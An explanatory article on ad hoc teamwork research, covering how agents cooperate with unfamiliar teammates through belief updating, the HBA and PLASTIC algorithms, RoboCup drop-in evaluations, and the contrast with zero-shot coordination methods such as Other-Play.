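# Ad hoc teamwork: building agents that cooperate without prior coordination

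## What problem did the 2010 challenge set?

Ad hoc teamwork is the artificial intelligence problem of designing an agent (a robot or program that acts on its own) that can cooperate with teammates it has never met, without arranging beforehand how they will work together. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), the standard statement of the problem, opens with an example involving people. A cyclist falls and is badly hurt in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. One needs to call an ambulance, another to check the victim's breathing, and a third to look for a doctor or a police officer. They all want the same outcome, but none of them knows who has a phone, who has had first-aid training or who runs fastest, and they do not all speak the same language.

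People cope with situations like this fairly often, and Stone and colleagues wanted machines that could too. They challenged other researchers to create an autonomous agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute.

The challenge is to build a single agent, here called the ad hoc agent, that can work in a team whose other members its designer cannot change. Stone and colleagues had in mind cases such as an earthquake to which several countries send rescue robots. Another case was old software that is still useful but hard to change, like the COBOL programs that retired programmers returned to work on before the year 2000. Someone who could redesign the whole team would settle positions and signals in advance, as robot soccer teams do before a match. The challenge rules out such prior coordination, including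 agreed roles, protocols and joint training, so the ad hoc agent has to assess its teammates and decide how to help. For example, a bystander with first-aid training should examine an injured cyclist unless another bystander turns out to be a doctor.

The idea had precedents before 2010. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, trace the field back to a 2002 paper by Rovatsos and Wolf and to work on robot soccer from 2005. The 2002 paper is only distantly related. Its method, ADHOC, which Rovatsos, Weiß and Wolf describe in *Multiagent Learning for Open Systems*, is a heuristic for sorting opponents into classes, so it involves recognising unfamiliar agents but not cooperating with them. The soccer work is much closer. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) proposed two techniques for a single player joining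 a team it does not know.

### Policies, best responses and conventions

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A best response is the policy that earns the highest team score with a given set of teammates. Finding one can be less obvious than it sounds, because a teammate may react to what the ad hoc agent does. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, imagine a new rover that joins an old one on Mars. Each turn both rovers choose one of three actions at the same moment, and the team receives the payoff in the matching cell:

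| | Old rover plays 0 | Old rover plays 1 | Old rover plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rover plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| New rover plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| New rover plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The old rover follows a fixed policy of playing whatever would have been best against the new rover's last action. If both have been playing 0, the team earns 25 a turn. The old rover will play 0 again, so the new rover's best move for the next turn alone is also 0, but repeating that choice would keep the team at 25 forever. If the new rover instead jumps straight to action 2, the team earns nothing for one turn, then 40 every turn once the old rover follows. Playing action 1 before action 2 is better still, because the team earns 10, 33 and 40 over the first three turns, a total of 83 compared with 80 for the jump. The best response to the old rover's policy therefore starts with a move that lowers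 the team's payoff on the first turn.

Sometimes several ways of acting together are equally good. When a phone call drops, either person can call back, provided both follow the same rule about who does. Such a rule is called a convention. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Agents that learn together can settle on a convention that no stranger knows, so high scores in self-play are weak evidence of ad hoc ability. Mirsky and colleagues report that joint training often produces agents that perform well within their team but poorly with unfamiliar teammates.

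### How to compare two candidates

Stone and colleagues called their challenge "ultimately an empirical challenge" and specified a test that compares two candidate agents. The test requires a collection of tasks called a domain (such as soccer matches against various opponents), a pool of possible teammates, and a numerical score for how well a team does on a task.

1. Sample a task from the domain.
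2. Draw at random from the pool a team of two or more agents whose expected score on that task reaches a minimum threshold.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, let the team perform the task, and add the score to that candidate's total.
5. Do the same with the second candidate, keeping the task and the other teammates as they were.
6. Repeat from the beginning with new tasks and teams, then compare the totals.

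The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for that domain and pool. Both candidates may know in advance what the domain and pool contain, but they do not know which teammates they will meet in a given round. The pool can be infinite, in which case the designer knows only some limits on the teammates, such as that none moves faster than two metres per second.

The threshold in step 2 is there for fairness. If the original team could not have done the task, a low score with the candidate on the team would be little evidence about the candidate. Stone and colleagues also require every agent in the pool to be competent, meaning that for each task, the agent must belong to at least one team whose expected score reaches the threshold. This condition is weaker than it looks, because in a domain where one strong agent can reach the threshold alone, a partner that merely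 keeps out of the way also counts as competent. That fits a little awkwardly with a challenge about teammates who can all contribute.

The totals from this procedure apply only to the domain and pool of teammates used, so they don't measure a general ability to work with strangers. For example, a soccer agent that always runs back to keep goal may well beat a more flexible rival when the pool is made up of forwards, but it would probably lose to the same rival when the pool is full of goalkeepers. Stone and colleagues treated the breadth of the pool and of the tasks as a way to set the difficulty, and they expected early work to keep both narrow.

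### A teacher and a greedy learner

The narrowest useful case has one teammate whose behaviour is fixed and fully known. In *To Teach or not to Teach?*, Stone and Kraus (2010) analysed such a case using an imagined pair of robots that collect cans on beaches. The old robot, which nobody can reprogram, knows of two beaches and always returns to the one with the better average haul so far. The new robot can also reach a third, richer beach, and it knows the true average for all three. The robots take turns and can communicate only by seeing what the other brings back.

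Formally, this is a version of the k-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with different payoffs. The new robot is the ad hoc agent, called the teacher, and the old robot is the learner. The learner is greedy: it first tries any arm that neither robot has pulled, then always pulls the arm with the highest average payoff observed so far. The teacher tries to maximize their combined expected payoff over a known number of rounds. It would always pull the best arm if it were acting alone, but with the learner present it may do better to pull one of the learner's arms so that the learner sees the result.

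We made up the numbers in this example, which is modeled on one of theirs. Arm A always returns 10, and only the teacher can pull it. Arm B returns 14 or 4 with equal chance, averaging 9, but it has been pulled only once so far and returned 4. Arm C always returns 5 and has also been pulled once. One round remains, in which the teacher pulls an arm and then the learner does.

If the teacher pulls A, the team gets 10. The learner then compares an average of 4 for B with 5 for C and pulls C, for a total of 15. If the teacher pulls B instead, its expected reward is 9. Half the time B yields 14, which raises its observed average to 9, so the learner switches to B and also expects 9. The other half of the time B yields 4 again, and the learner stays with C for 5. The learner's expected reward is therefore 7, and the team's expected total is 9 + 7 = 16. By teaching, the teacher gives up 1 (the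 difference between A and B) for a one-in-two chance that the learner gains 4 (the difference between B and C), so the team's expected net gain is 1.

Stone and Kraus proved several results that hold whatever the payoff distributions are:

- The teacher should never pull the learner's worse arm, C in the illustration. With one round left this is easy to see, since even if the learner then chose B the team could expect only 5 + 9 = 14, less than the 15 from pulling A. The proof for any number of rounds is considerably harder.
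- It should consider pulling the learner's better arm only when that arm currently has the lower observed average. If B already looks better than C, the learner will pull B anyway, and the teacher should take A.
- It should not teach while either of the learner's arms is still untried.

So the teacher's choice is always between A and B, and B is worth considering only when bad luck has made it look worse than C. Even then, either can be the better choice. When payoffs can take only a limited set of values, Stone and Kraus give an algorithm that works backwards from the last round to find the teacher's best action. In one run with 15 rounds to go, it computed the best action for 81,600 possible states, and in 80,300 of them the best action was not to teach.

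One might expect teaching to become more attractive as more rounds remain, since the learner has longer to use what it sees. Stone and Kraus found counterexamples. If the learner's worse arm has been lucky so far, the learner may pull it once more, be disappointed and correct itself for free, which leaves the teacher nothing to gain by paying for the lesson. (In our illustration this cannot happen, because C never disappoints.)

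It is reasonable to object that a teammate with known behaviour is hardly a stranger. Stone and colleagues answered in 2013 that a designer may know every existing type of rescue robot without knowing which of them will turn up at a given disaster. The ad hoc agent still has to work out on the spot how to act with those teammates, and adapt to them "as they are, not as they should be". That is a fair defence of the simplification, but it leaves out how to work out an unknown teammate's behaviour, which much of the later research has focused on.

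### What counts as ad hoc teamwork

By 2022 hundreds of papers used the phrase, and Mirsky and colleagues tried to fix its boundaries with three assumptions. (They call the ad hoc agent "the learner", which invites confusion with the bandit, where the learner is the teammate.)

The first assumption is no prior coordination, meaning that the ad hoc agent has had no chance to agree on roles or train with its teammates before the task begins. It may still know something about them, perhaps from an expert who has met them before, and the teammates may know one another.

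Second, the ad hoc agent cannot control its teammates. It can influence what they do, as the new rover does, but only through their existing policies. If they can learn, it cannot change how they learn.

The third assumption is a common objective. The 2010 paper assumed that everyone's goals were perfectly aligned, but Mirsky and colleagues also let teammates have individual goals, so long as these do not conflict with the shared one. Their example is a soccer player whose contract pays a bonus for goals and who may dribble when a pass looks wiser, while still trying to win. They are somewhat vague about how much conflict they allow, because elsewhere in the survey they exclude only individual goals that are "purely adversarial" to the shared one. Allowing individual goals is also why they class zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents with identical rewards must cooperate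 at their first meeting, as a special case of ad hoc teamwork.

Mirsky and colleagues then divide the ad hoc agent's work into four subtasks. The agent must represent what it knows about the environment, its own abilities and its possible teammates. It must model its actual teammates, for instance by classifying their behaviour. It must use that model to select actions. And it must adapt when it gets new information about the teammates, the environment or the goal. Most published methods address only some of these subtasks. The PLASTIC algorithms, which reuse experience with past teammates, address more of them than most. In the bandit problem, the teacher is given a model of its teammate, and nearly all the difficulty lies in selecting the action.

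### Pick-up soccer at RoboCup

The 2010 paper ended its discussion of soccer by suggesting that RoboCup, the annual international robotics competition, put robots from different laboratories on one team. The organisers did so from 2013, in "drop-in" games that tested whether a player could find a useful role among teammates programmed by other people. In the league for physical robots alone, the games drew 56 entries from 30 organisations over three years, according to Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*. To prevent private arrangements, the organisers announced the line-ups as late as they could, between half an hour and a few hours before a match. The players did, however, share a standard message format for reporting information such as their own position and the ball's. By 2015 its use was compulsory, and it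 included fields for a robot's intended role and for suggesting roles to teammates.

The games soon showed that the 2010 test requires a lot of data. The simulated two-dimensional league played seven drop-in games in 2013 and ranked nine entrants by average goal difference. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues then replayed the contest with 4,200 games covering every combination of entrants, and the team that had come last rose to third (*The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, 2014). Physical robots cannot play thousands of matches, so human judges in the physical robot league also marked each player's teamwork from 0 to 10 and were told to disregard individual skill.

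The other difficulty was that the 2010 procedure also rewards individual skill. Because it simply adds up scores, a fast robot with a good kick can do well even if it ignores its teammates. MacAlpine and colleagues saw this with their own entry in the simulated three-dimensional league. A version that only dribbled, never kicking the ball to where a teammate might get it, improved its average goal difference from 0.78 to 1.37. They attributed this to their player having better basic skills than most of its teammates. Goal difference doesn't show whether such play is selfish or a sensible adaptation to weak teammates.

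MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to separate teamwork from skill. To estimate skill, they had teams made up entirely of copies of one entrant play each other. They used the results to predict the average goal difference each entrant should have in drop-in games, where teams are mixed, based on skill alone. An entrant's teamwork score is its actual average goal difference in those games minus the predicted one.

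They checked the measure on ten players whose qualities they had set themselves, with one normal player and one deliberately bad teammate at each of five walking speeds. The bad teammates went for the ball even when an unfamiliar teammate was closer or already there. Over 1,260 games, the fastest bad teammate had a better raw goal difference than three of the five normal players, but the teamwork score ranked all five normal players above all five bad ones.

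In a second trial with a wider spread of speeds, the measure scored slow players too high and ranked one bad teammate above several normal players. MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding reference players with equal teamwork but different speeds, and shifting everyone's score according to skill. They also acknowledge a more basic concern. A team of copies has to coordinate too, so if an entrant's copies cooperate unusually well, the measure counts that as skill and lowers the entrant's teamwork score.

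They used the correction to rescore the ten entrants in the 2015 three-dimensional contest. The entry from their own university, which was programmed to avoid running into teammates, scored highest. Most of the players whose scores were low before the correction got in their teammates' way when going for the ball.

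## How can an agent work out what kind of teammate it has?

The teacher robot in the can-collecting example knew exactly how its teammate chose a beach. A soccer robot dropped into a team of strangers does not, and it has only a few minutes to find out. Learning an unfamiliar policy from nothing usually takes much longer than that, since the teammate could be doing almost anything. Much of the early research therefore gave the ad hoc agent a list to choose from. Each entry is a type, a complete policy that a teammate may be following, and the agent works out which types fit what it sees. The method is a loop:

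1. Start with a set of types and a probability for each, called a belief.
2. When the teammate acts, update the beliefs.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected team score under the new beliefs, then return to step 2.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do step 2. The agent multiplies its current belief in each type by the probability that a teammate of that type would take the action just observed. It then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the beliefs add up to 1.

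Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting in a narrow corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. One of them is the ad hoc agent. It thinks its teammate is equally likely to be a type that goes left 90% of the time or a type that goes left 30% of the time. If the teammate goes left, the agent multiplies its 50% belief in each type by that type's chance of going left, which gives 0.45 and 0.15. The first type accounts for 0.45 of the 0.60 total, so the agent's belief in it rises to 75%. A second move to the left raises it to 90%. The chance that the teammate goes left next time is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, so the agent should keep left too.

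The best-known general version of this loop is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy developed in 2013 and described in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). It is named after John Harsanyi, who introduced types to game theory in the 1960s, and the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards. For each action it could take, HBA considers every type the teammate might be and every reply it might make, weights each by its probability, and repeats the process for later moves.

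HBA also updates its beliefs within these imagined futures. An action can therefore score well because two types would respond to it differently, which would help HBA tell them apart, so HBA needs no separate rule for exploration. However, the number of futures grows exponentially with how far ahead HBA plans, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or examine only a sample.

### When the beliefs become correct

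Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, worked out when the beliefs can be trusted. Their first theorem shows that HBA's predictions of how the interaction will continue converge to the true probabilities if the teammate keeps to one type, that type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a probability above zero.

An agent can predict its teammate's moves correctly without identifying the teammate's type. For example, two types of teammate might both cooperate as long as the ad hoc agent does. If the agent refuses to cooperate, one type stops cooperating for good with a probability of 10%, and the other with a probability of 50%. Once the teammate has stopped, the two types behave identically, so the agent can predict every later move without ever being certain which type it has met. This uncertainty does not harm cooperation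 from then on.

A teammate that switches types is a bigger problem. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the teammate picks one of them at random each turn. Once it has played both actions, each type has given zero probability to something that happened, so Bayes' rule leaves no usable beliefs. Albrecht and colleagues show that adding the probabilities over time, instead of multiplying them, solves this case. But if the teammate always plays A, and the other type on the list plays A and B equally often, the additive rule settles on a belief of two-thirds in the correct type, whereas Bayes' rule would approach certainty. The additive rule is guaranteed to work only if the types eventually stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as each other. A designer therefore has to guess in advance whether teammates will switch types.

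Starting beliefs can matter even when evidence quickly outweighs them. Albrecht and colleagues ran HBA in 78 simple two-player games with ten candidate types, one of them correct. HBA often found the correct type within three to five rounds, yet different starting beliefs could still lead to different payoffs long afterwards. This happened because the beliefs had led HBA to make different opening moves, and the other player had adapted to those moves.

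### When wrong types are good enough

With real strangers, the correct type will usually be missing from the agent's list. Whether that matters depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues describe a teammate that alternates between left and right, and a task that is complete as soon as the agent picks the same side as the teammate. An agent whose list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated" predicts only about half of the moves correctly, but it succeeds by the second turn. An agent whose only type is "right, left, repeated" picks the wrong side every time, while always predicting that its next attempt will succeed.

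They then compared HBA using a flawed list with an ideal version that is always given the teammate's true type. If HBA is set to value finishing the task but not speed, it has the same guaranteed chance of finishing as the ideal version, provided it never falls into an endless loop like the one above and only picks actions the ideal version might also have picked. A stricter condition, called a probabilistic bisimulation, also guarantees equal speed. It requires that the situations in the task can be sorted into groups so that both versions move from group to group with the same probabilities. So a type can be wrong about what the teammate does, as long as the errors don't affect progress on the task.

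These conditions refer to the teammate's true type, so a designer can check them against known teammates but not against a stranger. The agent can't rely on its beliefs to detect a bad match either, because a belief of 99% in one type means only that the other types on the list fit worse, and every type on the list may fit poorly. Albrecht and colleagues therefore added a statistical test that runs during the interaction. The agent simulates what its favoured type would have done in the same situations and scores both the simulated and real actions. If the real actions would be very unusual for that type, the agent rejects it and can switch to a cautious default.

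### The two PLASTIC algorithms

HBA requires the user to supply the types. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) instead had the agent learn them from earlier teammates. Their approach, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), comes in two forms.

PLASTIC-Model fits a decision tree to the observed behavior of each past team. The tree predicts a teammate's next action through a branching series of questions about the situation. With a new team, PLASTIC-Model updates the probability that each tree describes the team's behavior. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that have turned out well so far. Each simulation uses one tree, drawn at random according to the current probabilities.

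PLASTIC-Policy plays many practice games with each past team and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to learn a good policy for playing with that team. It also stores its observations from these games. When it joins a new team, it finds the stored situation from each past team that is most similar to the current one, then compares what happened next in the two situations. The closer the match, the more it raises that team's probability. It then follows only the policy for the most probable team.

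PLASTIC-Model needs a good simulator of the task and enough time to search, but it can combine models of individual teammates, so it suits teams whose members it has never seen together. It can also replan if its models change. PLASTIC-Policy has to learn a new policy for each team. Because it does no planning during play, it works for tasks too complicated to simulate well, such as soccer with continuous movement. *E-HBA* (2015), by Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, combines the two ideas by using one set of policies both as types for the teammates and as advice for the agent.

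Learned models are rarely exact, and Bayes' rule treats inexact models harshly. If a model gives zero probability to a single action that then occurs, its belief drops to zero and can never recover. Both PLASTIC algorithms use a gentler rule called polynomial weights:

loss = 1 − the probability the model gave to the observed action

new weight ∝ (1 − η × loss) × old weight

The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number η (eta) is at most 0.5 and limits how much one action can count against a model.

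Suppose model A assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of a teammate's first four actions and 0 to the fifth, while model B assigns 0.2 to each of the five. Both models start with equal weight, and η is 0.5.

| Belief in model A | After four actions | After the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 99.8% | 0% |
| Polynomial weights | 86% | 84% |

Under polynomial weights, each good prediction multiplies A's weight by 0.95 and the miss halves it, leaving about 0.407 of the original. B's weight is multiplied by 0.6 every time, leaving about 0.078. A ends with 84% of the total weight, which seems more sensible for a model that was nearly right four times out of five. However, the table also shows that polynomial weights are slower to favour A in the first place.

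Barrett and colleagues state that the polynomial weights rule still converges on the true model if that model is in the set. This is right for teammates that never randomise, but not in general. If a teammate goes left 70% of the time, a wrong model that predicts left every time can end up with more weight than the true model. Over ten typical actions (seven left, three right) with η at 0.5, the true model's weight falls to 0.85⁷ × 0.65³, or about 0.088, while the wrong model's falls to 0.5³ = 0.125. The gap keeps growing after that. Bayes' rule would have eliminated the wrong model at the first move to the right. With polynomial weights, a good model can therefore survive a single mistake, but an overconfident model can also be favoured. The direct evidence that polynomial weights work better than Bayes' rule with unfamiliar teammates consists of informal tests whose results Barrett and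 colleagues do not give.

### Catching prey with student-written teammates

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in the pursuit game, in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey. The agent replaced one predator. The main tests used a 20 × 20 grid whose opposite edges join up. After each capture the prey reappears somewhere else, and the score is the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials. For comparison, they also had the agent copy its teammates' behaviour, which amounts to leaving the original team intact.

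Copying teammates was a poor way to help a weak team. The agent was tested with two kinds of teammate that move partly at random, and it knew both of their programs. It made 15.07 captures with the first kind and 14.47 with the second when it planned, but 6.12 and 2.60 when it copied them.

The harder test used 29 teams written by students for a course assignment that did not mention ad hoc teamwork. PLASTIC-Model had only four hand-coded models, none written to match these teams. It made 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 for copying, an improvement of about a third. The models predicted the students' programs very poorly, scoring 0.098 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than treating every move as equally likely. Rough types can evidently be good enough in this game, much as the theory allows.

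It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from recognising teammates. PLASTIC-Model searched ahead with an exact simulator of the game, so it may just have been a better predator than the student program it replaced. A planner that used one fixed model and never updated its beliefs would have helped to settle this, but the comparison did not include one. Teamwork was also hard to separate from skill in the drop-in soccer contests.

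Barrett and colleagues then replaced the hand-coded models with ones the agent learned from watching each student team for 50,000 steps. The agent did best when it had the current team's actual program, a little worse with a model learned from that team, and worse again when it had to pick the right model out of 29. In the hardest version, it had models of the other 28 teams but had never seen the current one. It made somewhat fewer captures than in the other versions but still did better than copying. All the differences were statistically significant.

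The students had taken the same course, so their programs might have been similar. They seem to have been, because removing the current team's own model lowered the prediction score only from 0.301 to 0.280. The researchers then gave the agent its 29 models and put it with the 12 best teams from the previous year's course, where it again did much better than copying. This was a fair test with new programs, although both groups of students took the same teacher's workshop at the same university.

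The agent also scored significantly higher when it first watched its new teammates for 100 steps and combined those observations with its records of the other 28 teams to build one more model. Its results did not differ significantly when it watched for only 10 steps.

### Recognising soccer teams

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Policy in half field offense, a simulated soccer task in which the attackers must score within 50 seconds, before the defence wins the ball or it leaves the defenders' half. The small version has two attackers against two defenders, and the full version has four against five. The agent joined a team chosen at random from seven. Six had finished in the top eight of RoboCup's 2013 2D simulation league, and the seventh was the basic program that many entrants build on.

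The agent had already practised with each of the seven teams for 100,000 episodes and had a policy ready for each, so the article's abstract is misleading when it calls them "previously unknown". The experiment tested how fast the agent could recognise which of these familiar teams it had joined.

After five episodes, PLASTIC-Policy rated the correct team most likely 90% of the time in both versions, and its scoring rate soon matched that of an agent told in advance which team it had. A simpler method, which tried out the seven policies and counted the goals, needed thousands of episodes to make much progress because it learned only whether each episode ended in a goal, while PLASTIC-Policy could learn from every movement of its teammates.

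The table shows how often the attackers scored with the alternatives. The figures for a team one attacker short come from Barrett and Stone's earlier report on the same task, *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (2015).

| | Two against two | Four against five |
|---|---|---|
| Team without the ad hoc agent | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| One policy learned from all seven teams together | 38.2% | 35.0% |
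| Trying out the seven policies | 41.8% after about 10,000 episodes | 35.7% after about 20,000 episodes |

Barrett and colleagues report PLASTIC-Policy's scoring rate only as a line on a chart. In the full version, the chart's scale stops at 38%, so recognising the team can have added no more than about three percentage points to the 35% that a single all-purpose policy achieved. The advantage was statistically significant from the third episode on. Still, recognising the team accounted for only a small part of the agent's contribution, most of which came from being a competent extra attacker that had practised with a variety of teammates.

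### How far the method stretches

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they solved a limited version of the problem. Their agent either knows how the environment works or has practised in it at length, and its teammates may react to what it has just done but do not learn. HBA is more general in principle, because a type can be any program that responds to the whole history, including one that learns, although someone still has to include a suitable learning program in the list of types.

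PLASTIC's most serious limit is that new teammates must resemble old ones in some useful way. If they do not, it plans with wrong models and can perform arbitrarily badly. An agent could use Albrecht and colleagues' statistical test to detect that no type fits and then switch to a safe fallback, but Barrett and colleagues considered it an open question how to compute a fallback with a guaranteed level of performance in tasks like these.

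In *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, Neves and Sardinha (2022) instead let the agent keep learning. It uses PLASTIC-Policy to find the most similar past team, copies the neural network it trained for that team, and continues training the copy with the new teammate. They report that in two-against-two soccer with five possible teammates, this worked better than learning from scratch and gave close to the best possible play from the start. If the agent played that well before it could learn much, the new teammates were probably not very different from the old ones.

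Mirsky and colleagues describe a shift from fixed lists of types towards neural networks that turn observations of a teammate into an embedding, a short series of numbers that summarises its behaviour. Similar teammates get similar numbers, so a newcomer can fall between known types. LIAM (2021) trains one network to produce the embedding from what the ad hoc agent sees and does, and a second to reconstruct from the embedding what the teammates saw and did. The agent uses only the first network after training, so it no longer needs access to its teammates' observations. MeLIBA (2021) assigns probabilities to a range of possible embeddings, and separates a teammate's lasting traits from those that change during play. The agent's policy takes this uncertainty into account, so the agent can learn to test a teammate before relying on it. Both methods still depend on the variety of teammates used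 in training.

PLASTIC-Policy also assumes a fixed team size, since it learns one policy for each whole team. Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), which Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows teammates to join and leave during the task. It computes an embedding for each teammate present and predicts that teammate's next action with a graph neural network, which can process any number of connected items. It estimates the value of a joint action by summing contributions from each agent and each pair of agents. The ad hoc agent then averages these values over its predictions of what the others will do and picks the action with the highest average, a procedure that Mirsky and colleagues trace to E-HBA.

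In 2024 Wang and colleagues introduced N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which the designer controls several members of a team rather than just one, but not all of them, and the number can vary. Their algorithm, POAM, trains one policy network that all the controlled agents share, and each agent forms its own embedding of its teammates. The controlled agents can therefore learn to work with one another in advance, but they still have to adapt to unfamiliar teammates during play.

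## How does ad hoc teamwork differ from zero-shot coordination?

The methods described so far adapt one agent to an existing team. Researchers in zero-shot coordination instead ask how everyone should train their agents so that any two can cooperate when they first meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have to deal with one another in traffic without having trained together.

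A simple game illustrates the problem. Two players who cannot communicate face the same ten levers, and each pulls one. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players share no names or numbers for the levers, so they could not have agreed on "lever 3" beforehand.

Self-play trains both players to pull the same 1.0 lever, chosen by chance, so every trained pair scores a perfect 1.0. But if two designers each train a pair this way and then put one agent from each pair together, the agents pull the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Testing agents with partners from other training runs is called cross-play. The 0.9 lever would have been a much better choice, because it is the only one of its kind and both players can see that. Self-play never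 leads to it, because a pair that trains together can always score slightly higher with a 1.0 lever.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes what training maximises:

self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and J is their expected joint score. A relabelling φ swaps interchangeable parts of the game without changing the rules or payoffs. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers in any way, but it can't move the 0.9 lever because no other lever pays 0.9.

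Suppose both players' policies are to pull lever 3, which pays 1.0. The relabelling sends the second player to each of the nine 1.0 levers equally often, so the average score is 1/9, or 0.11. If both policies are to pull the 0.9 lever, relabelling doesn't change their choice, and the score is 0.9. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and lever 3 otherwise, the average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest when p is 1, meaning both players always pull the 0.9 lever. In practice, the training program shows each player a differently shuffled version of the game and then trains them in the usual way.

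Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed, which sets the chance events in training.

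| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Ordinary self-play agents played very well with their own partners but very badly with each other's. In one case, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play score a great deal, but card prediction on its own raised it even more. Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are safe to play or discard.

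Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score within one training method is not good evidence that an agent can play with people.

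*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports a new best cross-play score in Hanabi from a simpler technique. It strongly rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training, then has them take their most probable action afterwards. The paper also proves that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough reward for randomness leads every run to the same policy. In some games, however, another policy that also treats interchangeable options alike scores higher.

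### The lever game with a stranger

Now suppose the lever game lasts many rounds and the partner is a machine that always pulls lever 3. An ad hoc agent that has seen this should also pull lever 3 and earn 1.0 each round. An agent that learned the one-round game by Other-Play pulls the 0.9 lever and gets nothing. It would earn 0.9 from the first round with another Other-Play agent, without having seen that agent play.

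An ad hoc agent's best first action, before it has observed its partner, depends on which partners it expects to meet. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that if all its possible partners come from self-play, it can do no better than pick a 1.0 lever at random. Suppose instead that a fraction q of the partners are Other-Play agents, which pull the 0.9 lever, and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine levers. The 0.9 lever then gives an average reward of 0.9q, and any other lever gives (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is the better first choice once q exceeds about 11%.

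Agents can adapt to a teammate during play in both problems, though people sometimes describe adaptation as the difference between them. According to *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026), players in zero-shot coordination must fix their strategies before they meet, which rules out adapting to a teammate. Hu and colleagues similarly write that there is no time to update a policy after training. That rules out retraining, but a fixed policy can still respond to what a partner does. For example, "repeat whatever worked last time" is a fixed policy. So is HBA, which uses the same rule to update its beliefs with every teammate. Treutlein and colleagues note that good policies for zero-shot coordination often establish a convention during play.

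### Is one a special case of the other?

Mirsky and colleagues' survey classifies zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which agents have identical rewards. This fits the agent's situation, since it must cooperate with strangers in both problems. It also fits the 2010 test, because a designer could fill the pool of teammates with agents from other training runs. However, identical rewards don't distinguish the two problems well, because the 2010 challenge also assumed that all teammates had the same goal.

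Other researchers distinguish the two by how the partners were built. Hu and colleagues require an agent to cooperate only with partners that were also built for zero-shot coordination. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) write that partners in zero-shot coordination trained with the same algorithm, while partners in ad hoc teamwork may not have. On this definition, the designer in zero-shot coordination chooses a training method for all the partners, which the designer of an ad hoc agent cannot do.

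Agreeing on a training method can amount to prior coordination. Two designers who agree to use Other-Play in the lever game have in effect agreed to pull the 0.9 lever, even if neither has mentioned it. Treutlein and colleagues showed the limits of such an agreement with a game of two levers and two rounds, in which players gain 1 when they match and lose 1 when they do not. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. These two rules score equally well under Other-Play, so separate training runs may learn different ones. Two agents with the same rule average 0.5 points over the game, whereas a repeater and a switcher average −0.5, because every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second.

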